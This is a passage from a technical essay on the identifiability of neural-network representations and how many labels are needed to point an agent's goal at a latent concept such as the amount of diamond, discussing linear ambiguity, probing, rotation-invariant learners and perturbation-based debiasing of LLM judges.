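2. Within each model, both probabilities have the same denominator, so it cancels. What remains is exp(f′(x)ᵀg′(a))/exp(f′(x)ᵀg′(b)) on the left and the same expression without primes on the right.
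3. Taking logarithms gives (g′(a) − g′(b))ᵀf′(x) = (g(a) − g(b))ᵀf(x), for every input x.
4. Choose m pairs of answers whose difference vectors are linearly independent in both models. Make these vectors the columns of two m × m matrices, L for the first model and L′ for the second. The m equations become L′ᵀf′(x) = Lᵀf(x).
5. L′ is invertible, so f′(x) = Af(x), where A = (LL′⁻¹)ᵀ.

The matrix A is the same for every input. The proof puts no restriction on f, which may be a deep and highly nonlinear network, because the log ratios are linear in f(x) for any f. The first stage of the iVAE argument used the same cancellation to show that the log ratio between two environments was linear in the sufficient statistics. The possible answers here correspond to the environments in that argument.

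The unembeddings have a matching ambiguity. Pick any answer y₀ as a reference and write g₀(y) = g(y) − g(y₀). If the embeddings span the whole space, then

g₀′(y) = A⁻ᵀg₀(y),

where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A's transpose. Only the differences obey such a rule. Adding one vector c to every unembedding multiplies the numerator and the denominator of the softmax by exp(f(x)ᵀc), which changes nothing. Roeder and colleagues state a linear rule for g itself, which overlooks this shift.

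For example, suppose a model predicts whether a mineral report will end in "rock", "gem" or "pencil", and one report describes three units of diamond and four of graphite.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the report | (3, 4) | (7, 11) |
| Unembedding of "rock" | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Unembedding of "gem" | (1, 0) | (2, −1) |
| Unembedding of "pencil" | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |
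| Scores for rock, gem, pencil | 0, 3, 4 | 0, 3, 4 |

Both models give "rock" a probability of 1.3 per cent, "gem" 26.5 per cent and "pencil" 72.1 per cent. The first model has a coordinate for diamond alone. The second model's first coordinate is the sum of the two minerals, but its unembeddings undo the mixing. If the two models' embeddings are related in the same way for every other report, their predictions always match, so no amount of prediction data can distinguish them.

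Many classifiers also add a constant, or bias, to each answer's score. Roeder and colleagues handle this by appending a 1 to every embedding and each answer's bias to its unembedding. Because the appended entry is 1 in both models, the remaining entries of their embeddings can be related by a matrix plus a constant shift, so the ambiguity becomes affine.

### How many answers are enough?

Step 4 needs m independent difference vectors, a requirement Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. With K classes, every difference between two unembeddings is a combination of the K − 1 differences from a single reference class, so a classifier needs at least m + 1 classes.

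With fewer classes, part of the embedding has no effect on the predictions. For example, a classifier that only distinguishes diamond from everything else might have an embedding of two numbers and a difference vector of (1, 0). Its predictions would then depend only on the first number. One trained copy could store the photograph's brightness in the second number, and another could store the square of the camera's serial number. No linear map would relate these two embeddings, even though the classifiers agree on every photograph.

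Roeder and colleagues regard the condition as mild, because m + 1 randomly chosen vectors almost never have linearly dependent differences. That is reasonable for language models, since even the smallest GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and embeddings of only 768 numbers. But standard image classifiers often have too few classes to meet the condition. A ResNet-50 has an embedding of 2,048 numbers and is usually trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, so at least 1,049 dimensions of its embedding space have no effect on its predictions. A vision transformer with an embedding of 768 numbers has enough classes on the same data. Even with enough classes, meeting the condition at random initialization is weak evidence that a model still meets it after training, since training may push the unembeddings into a smaller subspace.

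### Experiments with finite training

The theorem applies to models that make identical predictions, but two real training runs never quite produce such models. In 2020, Roeder and colleagues used canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to measure how close the representations of real models come to being linearly related. CCA finds the linear combinations of one representation that correlate most strongly with linear combinations of another. If the average correlation is 1, each representation is a linear function of the other.

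They first built a case in which the assumptions hold. They drew points from a two-dimensional Gaussian, divided them radially into 18 classes and added 20 dimensions of noise to the input. They trained a network on these points and used its predictions as the new labels, so that a network of the same design could fit the data exactly. They then trained two new networks on these labels from different random starting points. Each network had an embedding of two numbers, for which three classes would have been enough. The average correlation reached its maximum after about 4,000 training steps.

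The second test used small photographs from the CIFAR-10 data set. A contrastive model took a patch from the top half of a photograph and had to pick the matching patch from the bottom half among patches from other photographs. The 64-dimensional embeddings of pairs of such models became more linearly similar as training went on, as the amount of training data increased, and as the hidden layers widened from 64 units to 8,192.

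For the largest test, they ran about 2,000 sentences through each of the four public sizes of GPT-2 and compared every pair of models at the last hidden layer and three earlier layers. Because CCA can find spurious correlations among noisy dimensions, they first reduced each representation to its 16, 64, 256 or 768 directions of greatest variance, a procedure known as SVCCA. The last layers correlated much more strongly than the earlier ones. This fits the theorem, which covers only the layer that feeds the softmax.

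The GPT-2 result is suggestive but indirect. The theorem assumes that models have embeddings of equal length and make identical predictions, and the four GPT-2 models meet neither condition. SVCCA also discards directions with little variance, though these may still matter for some tokens. CCA, like the linear readouts in the LeJEPA simulations, can't distinguish a relabelling of the variables from a thorough mixture of them.

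More recent measurements are mixed. Nelson and colleagues aligned the representations of two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and measured the average remaining distance between them as a share of the representation's diameter. This error was 0.219 after the best reordering of coordinates, 0.150 after the best rigid alignment (a rotation, reflection and shift, with a common scale), and 0.131 after the best linear map. They call the linear alignment of such models excellent, which seems generous for an error of 13 per cent. Most of the improvement over reordering came from the rigid alignment rather than from the extra freedom of a general linear map.

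Nelson and colleagues also give a theorem for earlier layers. It assumes that separate training runs agree on the network's output and that the later layers hardly change small distances. The earlier layer is then the same across runs up to a rigid transformation, with an error of at most

ε = c√(2L + L²)Δ,

where c and Δ don't depend on the model, and 1 + L bounds how much the later layers can stretch or shrink small distances. If they preserve local distances exactly, L is 0 and so is the error. At L = 0.01 the square root is already 0.14, and at L = 1 it is 1.7, so the guarantee weakens quickly. The condition is hard to check in a large network, and the theorem is compatible with the GPT-2 result, because layers that distort distances strongly leave the earlier layers free to differ.

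### Agreement between models is not agreement with the world

The variable z doesn't appear in the proof by Roeder and colleagues. The matrix A relates one trained model to another, so Nelson and colleagues classify the theorem as statistical rather than structural. They also require the family of models to be rich enough that perfect training on infinite data produces equal predictions.

A structural result needs an assumption about how the data arise. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) supplies one for classifiers. The paper assumes that the latent vector z is a point on a sphere and that each class c has a central point v_c on the same sphere. Within each class, z follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution around v_c, with density proportional to exp(κv_cᵀz), where a larger κ makes the cluster tighter. It also assumes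 that the observation x is a one-to-one function of z, and that there are enough classes, sufficiently spread out.

Under these assumptions, a classifier that minimises cross-entropy, the usual training loss, recovers z up to a linear map. We can see why by working out the true class probabilities. If all the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

p(c | z) = exp(κv_cᵀz) / Σ exp(κv_c′ᵀz).

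This is a softmax of inner products, with z in place of the embedding and κv_c in place of the unembedding. The world therefore belongs to the family of models that Roeder and colleagues studied. A perfectly trained classifier matches the true probabilities, so we can apply their five steps with the world as the first model and the classifier as the second, which gives f(x) = Az. We get from statistical to structural identifiability only by assuming that the true probabilities have this form.

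The classes don't need to be meaningful. Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar theorem for a method that treats every training image as its own class and trains the network to recognise altered versions of it. They conclude that an "(almost) arbitrary classification task" is enough, as long as the labels fit the cluster assumption.

In simulations with five latents and 100 classes, a linear readout from the classifier's embedding explained 99.8 per cent of the latents' variance. The figure fell to 82.1 per cent with 20 latents and to 65.5 per cent with very tight clusters, although both cases still met the assumptions. Reizinger and colleagues also tested cluster distributions that broke the assumptions. The readout still explained 99.6 per cent of the variance with normally distributed clusters, but only 85.4 per cent with Laplace-distributed ones.

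Their tests on images are harder to interpret. A network trained only to classify objects by shape in the 3D Shapes data set also encoded their size almost linearly. A linear readout from its embedding had a correlation of 0.99 with the true size, compared with 0.21 for a linear readout from the raw pixels. But the data set has only four shapes, which give three difference vectors, far fewer than the theorem requires for a 512-dimensional embedding. A network can also classify shape perfectly without representing size. Something other than the theorem, perhaps the architecture, probably explains this result. In real photographs, linear readouts from two ImageNet classifiers predicted most human-annotated properties significantly better than chance. However, some of these properties, such as brightness, could also be read from untrained networks, and Reizinger and colleagues accept that the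 annotated properties are probably not the true latents.

Other structural results start from different assumptions. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* had already shown that a contrastive classifier can recover the true latents up to an affine map when an invertible function produces the data from them. In 2020, Khemakhem and colleagues published ICE-BeeM, which uses the same inner product as Roeder and colleagues' model, but as an energy that sets the probability density of x given y. They proved that its representation is unique up to a linear map without assuming any latent variables, and that further conditions reduce this ambiguity to order and scale. They also showed that ICE-BeeM can recover the true components of data from a generalised nonlinear ICA model, in which the components needn't be independent.

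The cluster assumption is more natural for photographs of minerals than for text. Applying it to a language model means assuming that the state of the world behind a passage clusters around a different centre for each possible next token, with the same spread for "diamond" as for "the". That is a strange assumption about how writing works, so the safest claim about language models is still the statistical one.

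### When the embedding has room to spare

Language models come in different widths, and their embeddings or unembedding differences may not fill the available space. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to cover both cases.

Let F be the space spanned by the embeddings f(x), and G the space spanned by the unembedding differences g₀(y). A model's predictions depend only on the inner products f(x)ᵀg₀(y), so any part of an embedding orthogonal to G has no effect on them. Marconato and colleagues define M as the orthogonal projection of G onto F, and N as the orthogonal projection of F onto G. Projecting the embeddings onto M and the unembedding differences onto N leaves their inner products unchanged. M and N always have the same number of dimensions, which the paper calls the model's effective complexity.

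A model of width three might have embeddings that use only the first two axes and unembedding differences that use only the first and third. The two sets share only the first axis, so M and N are both that axis and the effective complexity is one. The second entry of the embedding doesn't affect the predictions, so it can be any function of the text, such as the fourth power of its length. A model of width one could make the same predictions.

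Two models have the same next-token distribution if and only if they are, in the paper's term, extended-linearly equivalent. That means they have the same effective complexity, and there are matrices A and B, invertible between the relevant subspaces, such that

P_M′ f′(x) = A P_M f(x),

P_N′ g₀′(y) = B P_N g₀(y),

AᵀB = P_M P_N,

where P stands for projection onto the subspace in its subscript. When the diversity condition holds and the widths are equal, every projection is the identity and B is A⁻ᵀ, so we are back to the earlier theorem. Otherwise, the predictions put no limit on how the embeddings vary outside M, and the relation between two complete embeddings can be as nonlinear as we like.

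The theorem requires both models to have the same distribution over the same vocabulary. Marconato and colleagues point out that a softmax gives every token a positive probability, but some sequences never occur in real text, so no model of this kind can match the true distribution exactly. They expect a similar result for models with different vocabularies, restricted to the shared tokens, but haven't proved it. Models whose distributions match only approximately are a separate problem, which matters most for moving a goal from one model to another.

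### Which linear patterns all equivalent models share

Researchers have found many simple geometric patterns in language models. For example, the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is roughly parallel to the difference between the vectors for "lucky" and "luckiest". If an equally good model could lack such a pattern, the pattern may only reflect how one model happens to store information, rather than a fact about language.

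Marconato and colleagues therefore ask which patterns hold in all models with a given next-token distribution or in none of them. Parallel unembedding differences pass this test only within N. There, being parallel has an exact meaning in terms of probabilities. The difference between tokens a and b is parallel to the difference between tokens c and d if and only if, for some nonzero number β and every context s,

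log [p(a | s)/p(b | s)] = β log [p(c | s)/p(d | s)].

Outside N, the difference vectors can stop being parallel. Suppose the second entry of every embedding is 0, and the two difference vectors are (1, 0) and (2, 0). Changing the second vector to (2, 5) leaves every probability the same, but the two vectors are no longer parallel.

Another pattern, relational linearity, concerns questions. Take a passage s, append a question q and look at the embedding of the combined text, written f(s, q). The model represents the question linearly if, for all passages,

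f(s, q) = C f(s) + c,

at least on the subspace that matters for the possible replies. The matrix C and the vector c depend on the question but not on the passage. For example, s might be "All roads lead to Rome" and q "What is the written language?". If the equation holds, the embedding of the passage alone already contains everything in the embedding that is relevant to the reply.

Linear probing follows directly. For a question with the answers yes and no, the log of the ratio between their probabilities is the inner product of f(s, q) with w = g(yes) − g(no). Substituting the equation above gives

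log [p(yes | s, q)/p(no | s, q)] = (Cᵀw)ᵀf(s) + cᵀw.

This is a weighted sum of the entries of f(s) plus a constant. A probe with the weights Cᵀw can therefore read the answer from the passage before anyone asks the question.

Under the "all or none" theorem, relational linearity carries over to every equivalent model if the subspace for the replies lies within N and the directions of f(s) that the question depends on lie within M. Linear probing then carries over too, as long as the reply subspace contains the unembedding differences between the possible answers. If a probe finds diamond in a part of the embedding outside M, there may be no probe that finds it in another model with the same predictions.

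| Property | Do all models with the same predictions share it? |
|---|---|
| Ratios between token probabilities | Yes |
| Parallel unembedding differences within N | Yes |
| Parallel unembedding differences in the full space | Only guaranteed with diversity and equal widths |
| Relational linearity for a question | Yes, if it involves only M and N |
| Linear probing for a question | Yes, if it follows from relational linearity within M and N |
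| What a single coordinate tracks | No |
| Lengths and angles | No |

Marconato and colleagues note that their theorem guarantees parallelism only within N, yet researchers often see parallel differences when they plot the main directions of variation in a model's vectors. Large arbitrary distortions outside M and N would hide this pattern, so the distortions are apparently small in trained models. The widths that developers choose may happen to satisfy the diversity condition, or the training algorithm or architecture may favour models with small distortions for reasons that no identifiability theorem captures. Either way, trained models seem to be more regular than the theorem guarantees, which is encouraging but doesn't ensure that the next model will be.

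### Pointing to a concept through its answers

Using the concept of diamond in a goal requires a pointer, which is a rule that picks that concept out of the representation. Under linear ambiguity, "the first coordinate" is a bad pointer because it gives 3 in the first mineral model and 7 in the second.

Output tokens make a more stable pointer. Let s be a description of a situation and q the question "Does this contain diamond?". Define the pointer's value as the log-odds of the two answers:

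ℓ(s) = log [p(yes | s, q)/p(no | s, q)] = f(s, q)ᵀ(g(yes) − g(no)).

In an equivalent model, the embedding becomes Af(s, q) and the difference between the unembeddings becomes A⁻ᵀ(g(yes) − g(no)). Their inner product is

f(s, q)ᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀ(g(yes) − g(no)) = f(s, q)ᵀ(g(yes) − g(no)),

so the two matrices cancel and the value stays the same. In the mineral example, the log-odds of "gem" over "rock" are 3 in both models. In the first model the weights that compute them are (1, 0), and in the second they are (2, −1).

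Models with equal probabilities must have equal log-odds, so this result follows without the algebra or the diversity condition. The algebra also shows where to find the log-odds in each model. The readout direction changes between models by a known rule, so a pointer that stores the two tokens still works where one that stores the weights would fail.

Under the diversity condition, this applies to every linear readout. The unembedding differences span the whole space, so any vector of weights w is a combination of them, w = Σ cᵢg₀(yᵢ), and therefore

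wᵀf(x) = Σ cᵢ log [p(yᵢ | x)/p(y₀ | x)].

In the second model, the first coordinate is 7, which is the log-odds of "gem" over "rock" (3) plus the log-odds of "pencil" over "rock" (4). Even a badly mixed coordinate can be described exactly in terms of tokens, and that description refers to the same quantity in every equivalent model. So linear ambiguity is not an obstacle for a concept that we can name through the model's outputs.

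But the quantity we have located is the model's answer, which may be wrong. For years, jewellers tested for diamond with a probe that measured how well a stone conducted heat. Moissanite, a synthetic gem, also passes this test. Suppose a language model learns from sale records whose writers relied on the probe. Given a description of a moissanite that passed and asked whether the stone is a diamond, the best possible next-token predictor will give "yes" a high probability, because those writers would have written "yes". Every equivalent model will give the same log-odds, so they are identifiable even though they favour the wrong answer. The same would be true if the description mentioned the doubled facet edges that distinguish moissanite under a magnifying glass, as long as the writers didn't know what those edges meant.

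More training on correct answers would help only as far as the people who supply or grade the answers can tell a diamond from a moissanite, because the model would learn to predict the answers they accept.

The pointer can also be well defined without tracking anything. Marconato and colleagues consider the query "Whatever follows reply with 42", whose expected reply doesn't depend on the passage. The log-odds of "42" over any other token are the same in all equivalent models, but they carry no information about the situation in the passage. The theorems also apply to random strings of letters, because the analysis makes no assumption about where text comes from. To infer the fact from the answer, we would need an assumption that ties token probabilities to the state of the world, similar to the one Reizinger and colleagues make for images.

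For some concepts, the usual answer nearly always matches the fact. Almost any writer can tell from a passage whether it is in English. Diamond is harder, because the fact depends on atoms that the writer can't see. The log-odds also measure how strongly the text supports a "yes", not how much diamond there is. One certified stone and a vault full of them can both bring the probability of "yes" close to 1. An agent that ranked worlds by the log-odds would have little reason to prefer the vault, and might prefer the single stone if it were better documented.

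## How much extra information picks out one variable under each ambiguity?

A pointer built from output tokens has the same value in every equivalent model because it never refers to a coordinate. But some representations have no suitable outputs. A LeJEPA encoder, for example, produces only a code, so a goal about diamond has to refer to the code itself. The amount of extra information needed to pick out one variable in that code depends on the residual symmetry.

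### Without labels, even a permutation defeats the pointer

Suppose we write down a rule P before training. It takes the code ẑ and returns a number, which should equal G(z), the quantity the goal is about. Training may give us ẑ = h(z) for any h in the class H, including the identity. For the rule to work whatever training gives us, we need

P(h(z)) = G(z) for every state z and every h in H.

If h is the identity, P(h(z)) = G(z) becomes P(z) = G(z), so P and G are the same function. Replacing P with G then gives G(h(z)) = G(z). The rule therefore works for the whole class if and only if no transformation in the class changes the goal G.

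The amount of diamond fails this test even when the only ambiguity is a permutation. If training might have swapped the two latents, the code (3, 4) could come from a world with three units of diamond or from a world with four. A rule whose only input is the code must return the same number for both worlds.

The swap would not change total carbon, z₁ + z₂, but larger classes of maps leave fewer goals unchanged. If H contains all rotations and reflections, the goal can depend only on the length of the latent vector. If H contains all invertible affine maps, the goal must be a constant, because for any two states, some map in H takes one to the other.

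A cleverer rule could use statistics of the code over many inputs, for example by choosing the coordinate that is most often zero because diamond is rare. This might work, but someone would have to know in advance that diamond is rare. LeJEPA's Gaussian code has no statistic that could be used this way.

### Thirteen bits or 4,097 labels

If diamond is one of the latents in a representation with 4,096 coordinates, a signed permutation ambiguity leaves 4,096 × 2 = 8,192 candidates for the diamond variable. Choosing one takes 13 bits, 12 for the coordinate and one for the sign.

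Yes-or-no labels can supply these bits. Suppose the latents are independent, each is equally likely to be above or below zero, and a labeller says only whether diamond is above zero. Each answer rules out about half of the remaining wrong candidates. After 20 answers, the expected number of wrong candidates left is below 0.01.

An exact measurement gives far more than one bit. If the labeller reports 3.217 units of diamond, probably only one coordinate equals 3.217 or −3.217. If the scale is also unknown, we need a second measurement, because any nonzero coordinate can match the first with the right scale factor. If there is an unknown shift too, we need a third.

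If the monotone scale is unknown, we can still find the coordinate from the order of the examples. An unrelated coordinate puts n examples in the correct order, or exactly the reverse, with probability 2/n!. For ten examples, the chance that at least one of the 4,095 wrong coordinates does this is about 0.2 per cent.

That is enough to rank worlds by how much diamond they contain, but reading the amount requires more calibration points. The scale can follow any rising curve between two neighboring points, so we know only that the amount lies between their labels. With 11 points spaced evenly from 0 to 100 units, guessing the midpoint gives an error of at most 5 units, and with 51 points the error is at most 1 unit. Above the highest calibration point, we have no upper bound on the amount.

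Resolving an affine ambiguity takes many more labels. The readout has the form wᵀẑ + b, with 4,096 weights and a constant, and each exact label gives one linear equation. We therefore need 4,097 labelled states whose codes don't all lie in one hyperplane. With one label fewer, a line of readouts fits the data perfectly. A hundred photographs of the same stone in the same light count as roughly one label because they give nearly the same equation.

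Knowing that the ambiguity is only a rotation hardly reduces the number of labels needed. Zheng and colleagues show that, for standard Gaussian latents, unlabelled data can turn any invertible linear ambiguity into a rotation or reflection. Their method, whitening, uses the code's covariance to make its coordinates uncorrelated with unit variance. The correct weights then form a vector of length 1, but 4,095 exact labels still generally leave two such vectors, and choosing between them takes another label.

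| Remaining ambiguity | What we still have to find | Exact labels normally needed, d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed permutation | Coordinate and sign | 1 |
| Permutation with scaling | Coordinate and factor | 2 |
| Permutation with scaling and shift | Coordinate, factor and zero | 3 |
| Permutation with monotone functions | Coordinate, direction and a curve | About 10 for the coordinate, more for the curve |
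| Rotation | A direction | 4,096 |
| Linear | 4,096 weights | 4,096 |
| Affine | 4,096 weights and a constant | 4,097 |
| Arbitrary invertible | An arbitrary function | No finite number |

### Learners that can't use the axes

These counts assume exact labels and a learner that considers only the right kind of readout. A similar gap appears in learning theory, in work on how many examples an algorithm needs when most input features are irrelevant. For a goal about diamond, the irrelevant features are all the other latents.

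Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, compared two ways of penalising large weights in logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no label from a weighted sum of features. L1 regularisation penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, and L2 regularisation penalises the sum of their squares.

A learner is rotationally invariant if rotating every training input and the test input together never changes its prediction. L2-regularised logistic regression has this property, because rotating the weights along with the inputs changes neither the weighted sums nor the penalty. L1-regularised logistic regression lacks it, because its penalty, the sum of the weights' absolute values, can change under rotation. Rotating the weights (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and raises the penalty from 1 to 1.41, so the learner is biased towards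 weights that lie along an axis.

Ng proved an upper bound for L1 regularisation. Suppose that features lie between −1 and 1, and that some logistic model with only r nonzero weights, none larger than K, predicts well. If held-out data set the strength of the penalty, the learner comes within ε of that model's log loss with probability at least 1 − δ, given a number of examples of order

log n × a polynomial in r, K, 1/ε, log(1/δ) and C,

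where n is the number of features and C, which must be at least rK, is the largest total weight that the learner tries.

The lower bound applies to every rotationally invariant learner. For any ε below 1/8 and δ below 1/100, there is a problem in which the label is 1 exactly when the first feature exceeds a threshold, and the learner needs on the order of n/ε examples, where n is the number of features, to get its error rate down to ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Increasing n from 64 to 4,096 multiplies this requirement by 64 but only doubles log n.

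In Ng's simulations with one relevant feature and 100 training examples, L1 regularisation still had a very low error rate with 1,000 features. L2 regularisation's error quickly approached 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

The lower bound is a worst case over input distributions, so it may not apply to a particular learned code. Ng's list of rotationally invariant learners includes any that first run ICA. If the latents are independent and non-Gaussian, such a learner might recover the axes from unlabelled codes and then need few labels. ICA cannot recover the axes of a Gaussian code. The theorem shows only that the learner must fail on some distribution, which need not be that of the code.

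Earlier lower bounds of this kind also left open what happens once there are as many examples as dimensions. According to *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues, 2024), the error for a single relevant feature is at least 1 − k/d after k of d orthogonal examples. With 1,024 examples in 4,096 dimensions, this bound is 0.75, compared with an error of 1 for always predicting zero. At k = d the bound is zero, and ordinary linear regression finds the feature exactly if the labels have no noise.

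Warmuth and colleagues then added noise. In their setting, the learner sees each of d randomly oriented orthogonal inputs m times, and each label is the first feature plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². The expected squared error of any rotation-invariant learner, beyond the unavoidable noise in the test label, is at least

((d − 1)/d) × σ²/(σ² + m).

The proof resembles the argument about pointers. An invariant learner does equally well on every rotated version of a problem, so it can't do better than the best possible guesser does when the rotation is chosen at random. Warmuth and colleagues note that the argument extends to other groups of transformations, as long as the input distribution has the same symmetry.

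If the noise is as large as the feature (σ² = 1), the bound is about 0.5 with 4,096 labels. Lowering it to 0.1 takes 36,864 labels, and lowering it to 0.01 takes about 405,000. Careful labelling greatly reduces the number needed. If the noise is a tenth as large (σ = 0.1), the bound is about 0.01 with 4,096 labels.

Some simple learners that aren't rotation invariant do much better, such as a linear network in which each weight is the product of two trainable numbers. But breaking the invariance is not enough by itself. Adam, a training algorithm that adjusts its step size for each weight separately, also breaks it but tends to learn the noise before the relevant feature.

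Two other results cover different kinds of label. *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) considers inputs of ±1 and a label set by the product of two of them. If the inputs are uniformly random and there are at most d/log²d examples, any rotation-invariant learner is wrong at least 3 per cent of the time. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) considers yes-or-no labels, which are easier for a human labeller to give than numbers. It proves that gradient flow (training in infinitesimally small steps) is rotation invariant for a single-layer logistic model that starts from zero weights, and so must spread its learning over many irrelevant directions.

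Whether a component-wise code reduces the extra information needed therefore depends on the readout. An L2-regularised readout treats aligned and rotated codes the same, so its user still needs the larger amount of information. An L1 penalty helps little with a linearly mixed code, because reading diamond from it generally takes nonzero weights on nearly every coordinate.

### When two latents always move together

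The number of labels is not enough if the examples lack variety. Suppose every labelled sample comes from a mine where diamond and graphite occur in equal amounts, so the labelled worlds are (1, 1), (2, 2), (5, 5) and so on. A linear readout w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ matches all the diamond labels whenever

w₁ + w₂ = 1.

This is a line of mixtures that includes the correct readout (1, 0), the graphite readout (0, 1), an even blend, and stranger choices such as (3, −2). A million more samples from the same mine would not change the line.

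When several weight vectors fit the labels, ridge regression with a very small penalty picks the shortest. If the code is (z₁, z₂), the resulting readout is the even blend, 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂. If the code is the equivalent (z₁ + z₂, z₁ + 2z₂), the shortest weights are (2/13, 3/13), and the readout is about 0.38z₁ + 0.62z₂. Two equally good models therefore give different goals from the same labels. If the models' codes differ only by a rotation, the shortest weights define the same readout in both, but in this example that readout still gives graphite half the weight.

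A component-wise code leaves two candidates, the diamond coordinate and the graphite coordinate. One labelled world where the two amounts differ is enough to choose between them. At (5, 1), one candidate predicts 5 and the other predicts 1, so the labeller only has to say whether there are more than three units of diamond.

An exact label for the same world would also determine the linear readout, because 5w₁ + w₂ = 5 and w₁ + w₂ = 1 have only one solution. But if the labeller says 4.6 instead of 5, the linear readout becomes 0.9z₁ + 0.1z₂, while the component-wise choice doesn't change. That readout would give 100 units of diamond in a world that has 1,000 units of graphite and no diamond. This error matters most if an agent searches for worlds with high readings.

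The gap widens as more latents move in lockstep. With 64 such latents, a linear readout would need 63 more exact labels, from worlds that separate the latents in independent ways. A component-wise readout would need six yes-or-no answers, if each test world could split the remaining candidates in half.

An L1 penalty doesn't reliably find the right axis here, even in an aligned code, because all the mixtures between (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same sum of absolute weights. To benefit from having only two candidates, we must restrict the readout to a single coordinate.

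### Few-shot readout after DSReg

Zheng and colleagues tested a readout with this restriction. For each true factor, they used a handful of labelled examples to pick the one coordinate that correlated best with it and to set that coordinate's scale and zero. They compared LeJEPA codes before and after DSReg rotated them, measuring the share of each factor's variance that the readout explained on held-out images. A negative score means the readout did worse than always predicting the average.

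| Test with eight latents | All coordinates, best linear readout | One coordinate, before DSReg | One coordinate, after DSReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors that colour parts of an image | 0.918 | −0.081 | 0.882 |
| Objects that move along lanes | 0.924 | −0.143 | 0.899 |

In a separate synthetic test with eight labels, the one-coordinate score also rose from below zero to nearly that of the best linear readout, which scored 0.988 before and after the rotation.

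After DSReg, a few labels are enough to pick out a variable. The low scores before DSReg don't show how many labels a linear readout would need, because the readout in the test can't mix coordinates. On a thoroughly mixed code, it would fail however many labels it had. A linear regression trained on the same few examples would be the natural comparison. With only eight latents, nine exact labels would in principle determine an affine readout, so these experiments are too small to show the gap between 13 bits and 4,097 labels.

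A rotation in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million free parameters. When DSReg's assumptions hold, it finds these parameters without labels, so we need labels only to pick out one of the resulting coordinates.

### Changes that leave the target alone

People can also supply information about a concept without measuring it. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) applies this idea to panels of language models that grade answers. The models may agree because an answer is good, or because they share a bias toward long answers and neat formatting.

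In the simplest version of their model, the list of scores that the judges give an answer is

x = uq + vc,

where q is the answer's quality, c is a nuisance such as length, and u and v are perpendicular directions of length 1. If q and c are independent standard Gaussians, this is the rotation ambiguity of factor analysis again, so even unlimited scores can't reveal which direction is quality.

Shin and Sala break the symmetry by perturbing the answers, for example by making an answer more concise, putting it inside formatting tags or swapping the order of two competing answers. The same judges then score the perturbed answers. If the quality is unchanged, subtracting the old scores from the new ones cancels the quality term uq and leaves only a multiple of v plus noise. In this two-factor model, finding v also gives u, up to sign.

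For real panels of judges, the method averages the products of these score changes into a matrix. The matrix's leading directions are those along which the scores change most under rewriting. The method shrinks the scores along those directions, then weights the judges so that the combined score still varies between answers but changes little under rewriting.

Shin and Sala tested this on 12 data sets, using 32 pairs of original and altered answers for each type of change. Average error on numerical scores was 7.4 per cent lower than with the best existing method on each data set, and accuracy on yes-or-no judgements and preferences was 2.2 percentage points higher. The largest gains were 26.8 per cent and 5.3 points. An existing method did slightly better on the toxic-comments data set (74.7 against 73.9 per cent). Eight pairs per type gave most of the gain on numerical scores. Making the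 pairs required no true scores, but Shin and Sala used validation data to choose the types of change and tune the method.

Shin and Sala studied judges rather than world models, but the same trick works for a linear readout of diamond. Suppose we photograph a stone, change the lighting and photograph it again. The diamond hasn't changed, so the readout weights must satisfy

wᵀ(ẑ′ − ẑ) = 0.

With 4,095 independent changes of this kind, only one direction for w remains, and two ordinary labels then fix the scale and the zero. The total is still 4,097 pieces of information, but nearly all of them are easier to get. For example, someone who can't measure how much diamond is present may still know that making a lamp brighter doesn't create any.

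In a component-wise code, any coordinate that moves when diamond stays fixed can't be the one that encodes diamond. A single change that altered every latent except diamond would be enough to identify that coordinate.

The weak point is the assumption that the target stays the same. Burning the graphite out of a sample could also burn some of the diamond, and the readout would then learn to ignore part of what it should measure. Shin and Sala check their rewrites automatically, for example by requiring them to keep every number, but acknowledge that such checks can't guarantee unchanged quality.

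### Are a few thousand labels cheap?

Collecting 4,097 labels would take about 68 hours at a minute each. The 36,864 noisy labels in the earlier example would take about 15 working weeks, which a company training a large model could easily afford. Linear ambiguity would therefore add little expense if the number of labels were the only problem.

If ẑ = Az + b holds for every input, a readout learned from easy cases that the labeller can judge is also correct in hard cases that the labeller can't. The easy cases must vary every latent in enough independent ways, but they don't otherwise need to resemble the hard ones. The objection that the labels must cover situations the labeller can't judge is therefore too strong as stated.

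Some latents may hardly vary in the cases that people can judge. Let z₁ be the amount of diamond and z₃ the amount of moissanite, and suppose that none of the labelled samples contain moissanite. Then z₁ + cz₃ fits every label for any number c. With c = 10, a world with 100 units of moissanite and no diamond would be measured as having 1,000 units of diamond. More labels for samples without moissanite would not help. In a whitened code, the shortest weight vector that fits the labels would set c to zero, but only if the ambiguity left after whitening is a rotation, which it is not when the latents are correlated.

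Under component-wise ambiguity, this gap in the labels does no harm. The moissanite coordinate is constant across the labelled samples, so it can't match labels that vary, and the coordinate that does match them doesn't depend on moissanite. I think this is a bigger advantage than needing fewer labels, because it remains even when labels cost nothing.

 

Systematic labelling mistakes can mislead both kinds of readout. Suppose the samples include moissanite and the labeller counts it as diamond, so that every label equals z₁ + z₃. A linear readout can fit these labels perfectly, with no sign of a problem. No single coordinate fits them, so a component-wise readout leaves errors that may alert us. Its best match could still be the moissanite coordinate if most of the stones are moissanite, but one reliable laboratory measurement of a mostly diamond stone would then identify the diamond coordinate.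 The linear readout would need a reliable measurement for each material that fools the labeller.

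## What goes wrong when an agent optimises the wrong coordinate, a mixture or a distorted scale?

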